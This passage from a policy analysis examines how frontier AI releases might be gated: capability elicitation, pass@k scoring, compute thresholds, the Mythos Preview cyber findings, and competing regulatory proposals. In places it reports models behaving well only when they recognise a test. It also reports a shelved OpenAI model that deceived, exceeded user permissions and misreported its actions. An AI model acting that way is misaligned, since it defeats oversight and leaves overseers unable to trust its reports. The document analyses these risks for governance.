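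| Assets | Someone adds restricted data, expertise or equipment | Specialized data can improve performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation |

These gains are cheap compared with training a new model, and a good software setup can spread freely once somebody has worked it out. A developer can't anticipate every such gain. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that testers estimate what someone with given resources could get from the model in a given time, instead of looking for an absolute limit. Conditions can differ greatly even among AISI's own tests. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating task length, but used up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks.

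Goemans and colleagues want to keep tests before release and add other controls, such as monitoring after release and rules for the companies that build products on a model.

Elicitation also makes it much harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. Even after a hundred failures, a better test setup might produce the one success needed to prove the ability. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on LessWrong, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model, but argued that the company's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

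Models sometimes recognize tests, too. A model may write in its reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation, which developers call verbalized evaluation awareness. The test then understates the model's dangerous tendencies if it behaves better than it would with a real customer, or its capability if it performs worse than it could. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, questioned the idea that this awareness was going down. A fall in such remarks would be good news only if the model recognized fewer tests and hadn't just stopped mentioning them.

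### Scoring the results

Testers often let a model try each task several times. They can report how often a single attempt succeeds, or how often at least one of k attempts does, which they call pass@k. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of independent attempts, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate of one attempt | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
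| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 94% | 99.7% |

The same model can therefore look weak or nearly unstoppable depending on how many attempts it gets. In Epoch AI's collection, most benchmarks report results for a single attempt, but one from Anthropic reports results for 8 attempts and OpenAI's simulated networks report results for 16. The success rate over many attempts is more realistic if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the single-attempt rate is more realistic if the target shuts the attacker out after one failure. A capability threshold is incomplete unless it specifies the number of attempts.

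Small samples add to the uncertainty. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts has about a 6% chance of failing ten in a row, so ten failures don't rule out a substantial ability.

### From the test to the world

A model that scores well on a test may still perform poorly in practice. For some hazards, testers can directly measure how much a model helps people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes simulations that compare how well novices with and without a model carry out a core sequence of steps in an attack.

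This is close to what Anderljung and colleagues want reviewers to count, but it requires many participants. Suppose 15 of 50 people succeed with the model and 10 of 50 succeed without it. The model appears to add 10 percentage points to the success rate, but the plausible range runs from a 7-point reduction to a 27-point increase, so reviewers could disagree about whether the result is reassuring or alarming.

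The system that customers use may also differ from the one that testers examined. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) looked at nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published evaluation. Since May 2024, for example, DeepSeek has several times replaced the model that customers get when they request "deepseek-chat".

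Abraham and Bucknall relied on public information, so they don't show that companies are secretly serving untested models. A regulator with legal access could check a company's records, but a hospital usually can't. The hospital may therefore learn little about the product it uses in September from a description that was accurate in March.

### Training computation as a shortcut

A threshold based on training compute can miss models that advance the frontier, though regulators have an obvious reason to prefer a number developers can count, since tests can go wrong in many ways. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The trigger in *Certified Safe* would have missed these models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the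 frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's case for looking at other measures.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions and Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more. The threshold could still catch some of the models that worry regulators most.

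IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models. He said the company had since June proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a tenfold reduction would offset about 3.3 years of progress. It would also cover more models that pose no special danger.

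Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it to help set common limits on development. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, since it leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, and the index scores come from varying test setups, so small differences may not mean much. The difference between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss because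 the two measures rank the models in opposite orders.

Computation used while answering makes training compute an even weaker proxy for capability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that uses more computation to answer. Ansari still thinks training thresholds are useful as a pre-screen. They make it easy for a regulator to draw up a first list of models to test, but a model's absence from the list is weak evidence that it's harmless.

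### Two capabilities in one model

Mythos Preview shows how much a gate's decision can depend on the way a model's capabilities are described. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* grouped finding flaws, writing exploits and automating attacks as significant advances and called for urgent action by policymakers. Epoch AI looked separately at finding flaws and exploiting them, and reached different conclusions about each.

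On an index combining the exploit benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good because several tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, and other comparisons had relied on nearly saturated benchmarks.

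The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Across 21 organizations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws in May was 262% above the 2025 average, or about 3.6 times as high. But

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

and Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits. If spending on the search also rose 3.6 times, the model found flaws no more efficiently than earlier tools. To settle the question, testers would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

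Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as elite security researchers. But a start-up called AISLE reported that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, the model reported five flaws, of which the maintainers found one to be real but minor and four to be false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools had. Curl is a demanding test because other AI tools had already searched its code, but the result suggests that those tools were good at finding flaws.

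Now suppose a gate has to decide whether to release Mythos Preview to the public.

| Description the reviewer receives | Likely decision | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Excellent at hacking" | Refuse the release | Many defenders lose a useful tool, including for work that older models already do well |
| "About as good as GPT-5.5", from tests of the early version | Release with GPT-5.5's safeguards | Attackers get a much better tool for writing exploits |
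| "A large advance in writing exploits, with an unclear gain in finding flaws" | Let the public search for flaws, block exploit writing, and give vetted defenders full access | The safeguards fail, or they block legitimate work |

The most detailed description leads to more deployment than the first and less than the second, as you'd expect if accuracy can correct errors in either direction. The choice is still hard because the two abilities help each other. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can write an exploit to check that a flaw is real. If engineers can find the same 20 flaws by checking 40 reports instead of 200, the model has saved them a lot of work without finding more flaws. A safeguard that blocks all exploit writing would remove some of that benefit, which is a good reason to exempt vetted defenders.

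The 7-month estimate could also help a reviewer decide how long to restrict a model. If other developers followed the trend, they would match Mythos Preview in about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was competitive on one exploit benchmark by late June. A reviewer who set a 7-month restriction in April would have needed to reconsider it within three months.

### Matching a system to a job

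Prunty and colleagues developed their capability profiles to help employers decide whether an AI system can do tasks such as scheduling meetings or answering complaints. Hazard tests don't help with that decision. The researchers chose 18 general abilities, in areas such as memory, planning and understanding other people, and used a language model to rate from 0 to 5 how much of each ability a benchmark question demands. A system's successes and failures on the rated questions show the level of demand at which each of its abilities fails.

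Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems this way and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each ability was to their work. How well a system suits a job depends on how strong it is in the abilities that matter most for that job. The systems' strengths varied more between abilities than between model families. Different kinds of work mostly relied on the same core abilities.

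This separation means that an employer needs only the profile of each new model, because job demands change more slowly than the technology. The profiles could also help an employer predict failures. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures is easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails at random, since people know when to step in.

But the employees rated how important each ability was, without specifying the minimum level a job requires. Suppose a complaints job gives a weight of 80% to memory and 20% to understanding people, and a system scores 5 and 1. Its weighted average is 4.2 out of 5, but if the job needs at least a 3 in understanding people, the system will still upset customers. Prunty and colleagues therefore offer the scores as a way to choose which systems to trial, and say the scores don't replace a trial. Their work supports the claim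 that better descriptions could help buyers, but it hasn't yet shown that buyers with profiles deploy more systems or choose better ones.

### Why no rulebook can clear every safe program

Even with all of a program's code and unlimited time, a reviewer can't always classify the program correctly. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who decides whether to run programs written by an AI agent. One rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden action, illustrated in the paper as opening a safe. The gatekeeper has one rulebook of permitted programs and another of prohibited ones, and every entry needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

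The prohibited rulebook can be complete because if a program opens the safe after 500 steps, anyone can run it for 500 steps and see. The permitted rulebook can't be complete, because Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

To see why, suppose a program searches for the solution to a puzzle and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if the puzzle has no solution. If the permitted rulebook had evidence for every safe program and no unsafe one, the gatekeeper could alternate between running the search and looking for evidence of safety. One of the two would eventually succeed, so the gatekeeper could tell whether any such search would ever end, which Turing proved impossible.

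Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Whether the program is safe depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true. Adding rules can't cover every program, because any rulebook that makes no mistakes leaves out a permitted program about as long as the rulebook itself. A time limit makes every program checkable, but for some programs the check takes nearly as long as the limit.

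The paper's positive result is more useful to someone designing a gate. Instead of classifying every program, a gatekeeper can work from a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and leaves out the other safe programs. For instance, a company might guarantee approval to programs that contain no instruction for opening the safe and no way to create one. The gatekeeper can check that by reading the code. It will reject some harmless programs that contain the instruction but never reach it, which the company may accept.

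The theorem is a worst-case result about an agent's programs and doesn't apply directly to the release of a model. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, programs designed to cause trouble created the difficulty, and ordinary ones rarely did. Someone reviewing a model estimates probabilities and weighs them against benefits, which doesn't require a proof of safety. For agents' programs, though, the theorem limits what better identification can achieve, because a gate that never lets an unsafe program through will always block some safe ones.

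### Developers' incentives

Developers usually know their models best, but they have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate what the models can do. Customers and investors pay for impressive abilities. A commentator quoted by Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, thought Anthropic's claims seemed "overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance at 50/50. Epoch AI later concluded that the abilities weren't just hype. Its review also shows that outsiders had trouble judging them because some had data only from the weaker early version.

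A gate gives developers the opposite incentive, because a company that expects an impressive result to delay its product has less reason to look hard for the best setup. It can run a half-hearted test and honestly report the low score. Boeing had a similar incentive to describe MCAS as a small addition. Regulators can look for understated capabilities by comparing what a company tells them with what it tells customers, as California did with Tesla, and by asking how much effort the company put into elicitation.

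Outside tests help in both cases, but companies can make them hard to run. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study had terms of service that restricted benchmarking, or restricted competitive uses in ways that could discourage it.

Companies sometimes argue for stricter rules for themselves. McCandlish said that Anthropic's proposed 10²⁵ threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently and so has more of them just below the current threshold. That makes the proposal more credible, although saying so also advertises Anthropic's efficiency to customers and investors.

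### A capable model that failed on behavior

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On September 28 the company confirmed it wouldn't release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

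These are propensities, so a gate that measured only capability could have approved the model. Common safeguards wouldn't have helped much either. Identity checks and blocked requests protect against dangerous customers, but this model might exceed its permissions even when an honest customer asked for something harmless. Its improved ability to work alone made this worse, because people who leave it running for hours can't catch mistakes they would have caught by supervising every step.

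OpenAI could compare the model with its predecessor. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the new model did worse on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorized scope and one about reporting its own actions. A developer can notice that kind of decline without knowing exactly how much deception would be acceptable. The decision to scrap the model also shows that accurate identification can stop a release, in this case at a gate the developer ran itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the result but objected that a private company had made the decision alone.

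Rare misbehavior is much harder to detect than a decline from one model to the next. If testers run 1,000 tasks and the model never exceeds its permissions, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. In a product that handles 10 million tasks a day, that would mean up to 30,000 daily violations. Running 10,000 tasks without a violation would lower the upper limit to 0.03%, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as with customers.

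## Which gate designs reduce delay?

Better tests would shorten some reviews, but a developer's wait also depends on when the review starts, whether it has a deadline and what the developer can do about a refusal. In 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies, two members of Congress and a think tank proposed new ways to control the release of frontier models, but several of them left these questions open.

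### The AI companies' proposals

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal agency similar to the FAA. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results, and an independent evaluator would publish a review.

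The agency could step in if the developer hadn't published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or didn't get enough time or access, or if either found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Anthropic also suggests that lawmakers could limit the agency's power by forbidding it to act on its own estimate of the risk, or by making it go to court to stop a model.

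These limits would make it harder to hold up a model for political reasons. But the framework sets no deadline for a review, so an official who wanted a delay could almost always argue that the evaluator needed another month. The agency could also stop a developer from releasing new models until the developer corrected a violation, so a missing document could delay a harmless product.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The size limits partly address that concern because they exempt most start-ups. But a company growing fast enough to challenge Anthropic would soon exceed those limits.

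In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be like FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers under the supervision of the SEC. Developers would submit any model that exceeded certain benchmark scores up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the US. Hassabis doesn't explain what would happen if the review took longer than 30 days, or how a developer could appeal.

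The body would keep updating the benchmark scores as AI improved. If the scores rose with the frontier, the number of reviews would stay small, which would limit delay. But a model dangerous enough to review in 2026 might be exempt in 2028 because better models had overtaken it, even if it was just as dangerous.

The most detailed criticism, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, Council on Foreign Relations), compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the issuers they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Hassabis wants most of the board to be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. FINRA has a similar rule, but people still accuse it of going easy on the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports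 that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but used it on none in the first year. A consulting firm that advises securities lawyers thought at least 13 deserved the label.

A reviewer like that probably wouldn't cause much delay. The danger is false approvals.

Nguyen and colleagues also think the science of testing is too immature to support confident certificates. They would rather certify a developer's safety processes and monitor them continuously than certify one model at one moment. This could save a lot of time, because a developer wouldn't need a new certificate for every release. But a developer with good processes can still produce a dangerous model, so someone would have to check the most capable models individually.

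OpenAI's Sam Altman wants an international forum led by the US and modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, it would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and enforce compliance by controlling access to frontier models and markets. A certificate that many countries accepted could replace several national reviews. But governments would have to agree on the standards first, and the EU couldn't finish its own on time. Axios also warns of regulatory capture. That risk applies to all three executives' plans, since their companies already have the lawyers and government contacts to get through complicated certification.

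OpenAI has a separate plan for the US, which includes an outside evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this evaluator couldn't block a release.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would let a developer release a frontier model as soon as it publishes a report on the model's uses and risks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization. This government-licensed private company would report on the developer's safety practices at least every six months.

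The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so it has to consider the benefits that would be lost if it refused the model. However, the bill gives verifiers a reason to be too cautious. A verifier can lose its license if a model it assessed turns out to be too risky and it hadn't recommended adequate repairs, but the bill has no matching penalty for needless warnings. On the other hand, the developer pays the verifier and could prefer a lenient one.

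If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Secretary can issue a provisional order first and justify it in full later. The deadlines work like this:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The developer asks for a hearing | Within 10 days of receiving the provisional order |
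| The Secretary decides | Within 30 days of the request |
| The provisional order expires | After 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that comes first |
| A final order expires | After 90 days, unless the Secretary makes a new finding |

A model could therefore be off the market for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to look at the evidence again. The developer couldn't go to court until the final order, except on constitutional grounds. The 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 would have fit within these limits, so the bill wouldn't necessarily have brought the model back sooner. But the Secretary would have had to describe the danger and state what would end the order, which Anthropic didn't know in June.

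The bill also makes this procedure the government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid that rule by giving a different reason, such as a smaller threat to national security.

Its biggest technical weakness is the trigger of 10²⁶ operations, which officials may raise but not lower. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less computation than that. Those models would fall outside both the emergency procedure and the limits on using other laws against them.

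King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the FRONTIER Act the most promising bill so far because it leaves the technical standards to verifiers, who can update them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes the bill for doing so little to set up that office, which would have only 180 days to write three sets of rules.

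### Third Way's mandatory review

In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) objects that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. The paper, from the center-left think tank Third Way, proposes mandatory vetting of frontier models, defined by both training volume and capability. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and any decision to block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible.

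Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could run the review. Sexton admits both have problems. A government agency can take years to act, and a president could use it against a company for political reasons. Private verifiers might approve whatever their customers want and would have more trouble getting classified information.

Third Way's proposal would have reviewers judge whether a model is "safe to release" but doesn't define how safe it must be or set a time limit. Without these details, nobody can tell whether the gate would delay a model by a week or a year.

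The table compares the five proposals. "Open" means that the proposal, or Axios' description of it in Altman's case, doesn't settle the question.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers action | Time allowed | If time runs out | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A federal agency, possibly through a court | Over 10²⁵ operations and a large developer | Open | Open | Fast court review, as an option |
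| Hassabis | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Benchmark scores | Up to 30 days before release | Open | Open |
| Altman | A US-led international forum | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model above 10²⁶ operations | No review before release; 45 days for a provisional order | The order expires | A hearing, then a court |
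| Third Way | CAISI or private verifiers | Training volume and capability | Open | Open | Open |

As of early December 2026, developers still work with the voluntary federal review from the June executive order. Hassabis had hoped to have the standards body running before the end of the year, and Kahn reported in July that the White House was considering the idea. The FRONTIER Act went to committee that month. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) expected many of the current proposals to struggle to become law.

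### Alternatives to a gate

Some states already regulate frontier developers without requiring approval of their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They must also post a report before releasing a powerful new model (eWeek, *Anthropic Backs SB 53*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

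These laws cause very little delay. Anthropic noted that SB 53 made mandatory the practices it and other developers already followed, so their main new work is paperwork. That may be why the laws passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the states' most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

Disclosure also weakens one part of the case for gates. If the main benefit of a gate is that buyers get accurate descriptions, a law can require those descriptions without letting anyone refuse a release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats California's law as a way to collect evidence for later policies. But if a published report shows that a model is dangerous, the state still needs a separate power to stop it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also argues that transparency alone is no longer enough because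 AI is advancing quickly.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on the same subjects. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of such rules. One national rule would save developers from meeting several deadlines for the same incident, but it would also prevent states from trying stricter rules.

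Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as organizations. Officials could examine how a company protects its secrets, watches for sabotage by employees and decides what to release, without reviewing each model. They would also avoid arguments about how to count computation, such as whether to include work repeated after a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. But this approach saves time only if it doesn't also require approval for each model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't specify what developers would have to do.

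Liability avoids delay by letting a company release a model immediately and making it pay for any damage. But Lorica points out that a court may struggle to tell a fault in the model from a mistake by the business using it. Insurers would also have little history to help them set prices.

Very large accidents are a bigger problem for liability, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but if the developer has only $10 billion, its expected payment is $100 million. The developer could profit from releasing a model whose expected harm far exceeds its benefits. Liability works better for ordinary mistakes, where a gate is hardest to justify.

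### Features that save time

Published thresholds let a developer design suitable safeguards while it trains the model. The FRONTIER Act would help by giving developers at least 180 days' notice before a new compute, revenue or spending threshold took effect. Officials can publish the required score and still keep the test questions secret, as Hassabis suggests, so that developers can't train a model on the answers.

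A fixed review deadline limits delay and makes political pressure harder to apply, provided that officials can't keep pausing the clock by asking for more information. The law also has to set a default for when the deadline passes without a decision. Automatic approval, the rule for drugs under the 1938 law, may let a dangerous model through if the reviewer is understaffed, while automatic refusal lets officials block a model by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise is to automatically approve models that did well in early tests and allow one short extension for the others, with written reasons.

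Much of the burden could come from updates. If a developer releases one new model and eight updates in a year, and each needs a 30-day review, the reviews take 270 days. If only two updates change the model's dangerous capabilities or weaken its safeguards, reviewing just those and the new model takes 90 days. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires a new report only after a "substantial modification", such as publishing the weights. Reviewers would need to compare each update with the last version they examined, because ten small changes can add up to a large one.

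Developers could avoid even some important reviews by agreeing on changes in advance, as medical device companies do. A plan might let a developer retrain a model without a new review if the model still scored below a certain level at writing exploits and its safeguards still blocked 99% of a set of harmful requests. Giving the model unsupervised internet access would need a new review. This would work best for routine improvements, since frontier developers often can't predict what a much larger training run will produce.

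Staged access reduces the harm from any remaining delay and lets the developer earn some revenue in the meantime. But the first customers get an advantage over their competitors. A published rule for choosing them would make favoritism harder, and an end date would stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent.

Written reasons help a developer fix the right problem after a refusal, and make a political decision easier to challenge. The reviewer should also record long delays and withdrawn applications, so that the figures include cases like General Motors' self-driving car.

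None of these rules will work without enough staff. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each of which needs 30 days to test a model. If six models arrive on the same day, the last two won't be finished until day 90, whatever the official deadline is. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and wants at least $100 million. The extra $85 million is a lot for a small agency but not for the industry. An eight-day delay would cost a developer about the same amount, $86 million, on a single model that would otherwise have earned $1 billion, under the earlier assumption that revenue falls steadily to zero over 26 weeks.

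Money won't solve every staffing problem. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Nguyen and colleagues want rules against conflicts of interest, but they also want scholarships and stable careers for evaluators. Doing both is sensible because most of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them.

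### One model with two sets of rules

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable has strong safeguards for hacking and biology and is available to the public. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

As with Mythos Preview, knowing which abilities are dangerous allows a narrower decision than refusing release. Fable's safeguards restrict those abilities, but a security company or a medical laboratory can ask for access to them, and the public can use the model for other work.

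The public would have lost a lot if Anthropic had withheld the whole model. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, while Claude Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored about 21%.

Anthropic chose these conditions itself, so the release doesn't show that a government reviewer would have chosen them. In June it had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a similar arrangement, and the government forced both offline three days later because officials doubted the safeguards. To approve a release, a reviewer therefore needs both an accurate description of the dangerous capability and good evidence that the safeguards work.

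### Counting the days

Suppose a developer finishes training a model that is very good at writing exploits. The developer needs 21 days for its own tests, so without a gate it would release the model on day 21. The model's safeguard against hacking has a flaw that reviewers will find.

Under the slow design, the threshold is secret and the review starts only after the company finishes its tests. The reviewers are busy for two weeks, then take 30 days to examine the model. They reject it for "unacceptable cyber risk" and give no details. The company spends 20 days looking for the problem and then fixes it, and the reviewers repeat the 30-day review.

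Under the fast design, the developer knows the threshold and submits the model as soon as training ends. By day 21 the reviewers have seen enough to let vetted security teams use it. On day 30 the reviewers explain exactly how they got past the safeguard. The developer needs a week to fix it, and the reviewers take five days to test the fix.

| Step | Slow design | Fast design |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | Days 0–21 | Days 0–21 |
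| Wait for reviewers | Days 21–35 | None |
| First review | Days 35–65 | Days 0–30 |
| Repair | Days 65–85 | Days 30–37 |
| Second review | Days 85–115 | Days 37–42 |
| Access for security teams | Day 115 | Day 21 |
| Public release | Day 115 | Day 42 |

The slow gate delays the public release by 94 days and the fast one by 21. If revenue falls to zero over 26 weeks, the developer loses about 77% of it under the slow gate and 22% under the fast one, or somewhat less if the security teams pay for early access. If the safeguard had worked the first time, the delays would have been 44 and 9 days.

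The fast design's five-day check of a repair could miss a new flaw that a full review would have caught, so reviewers should repeat more of the tests when the repair changes the model itself.

Of the 73 days saved, 38 come from telling the company exactly what was wrong and rechecking only that. Starting the review earlier saves another 21 days, and having reviewers available saves the other 14. A government could save these last 35 days without describing the model's capabilities any more accurately.
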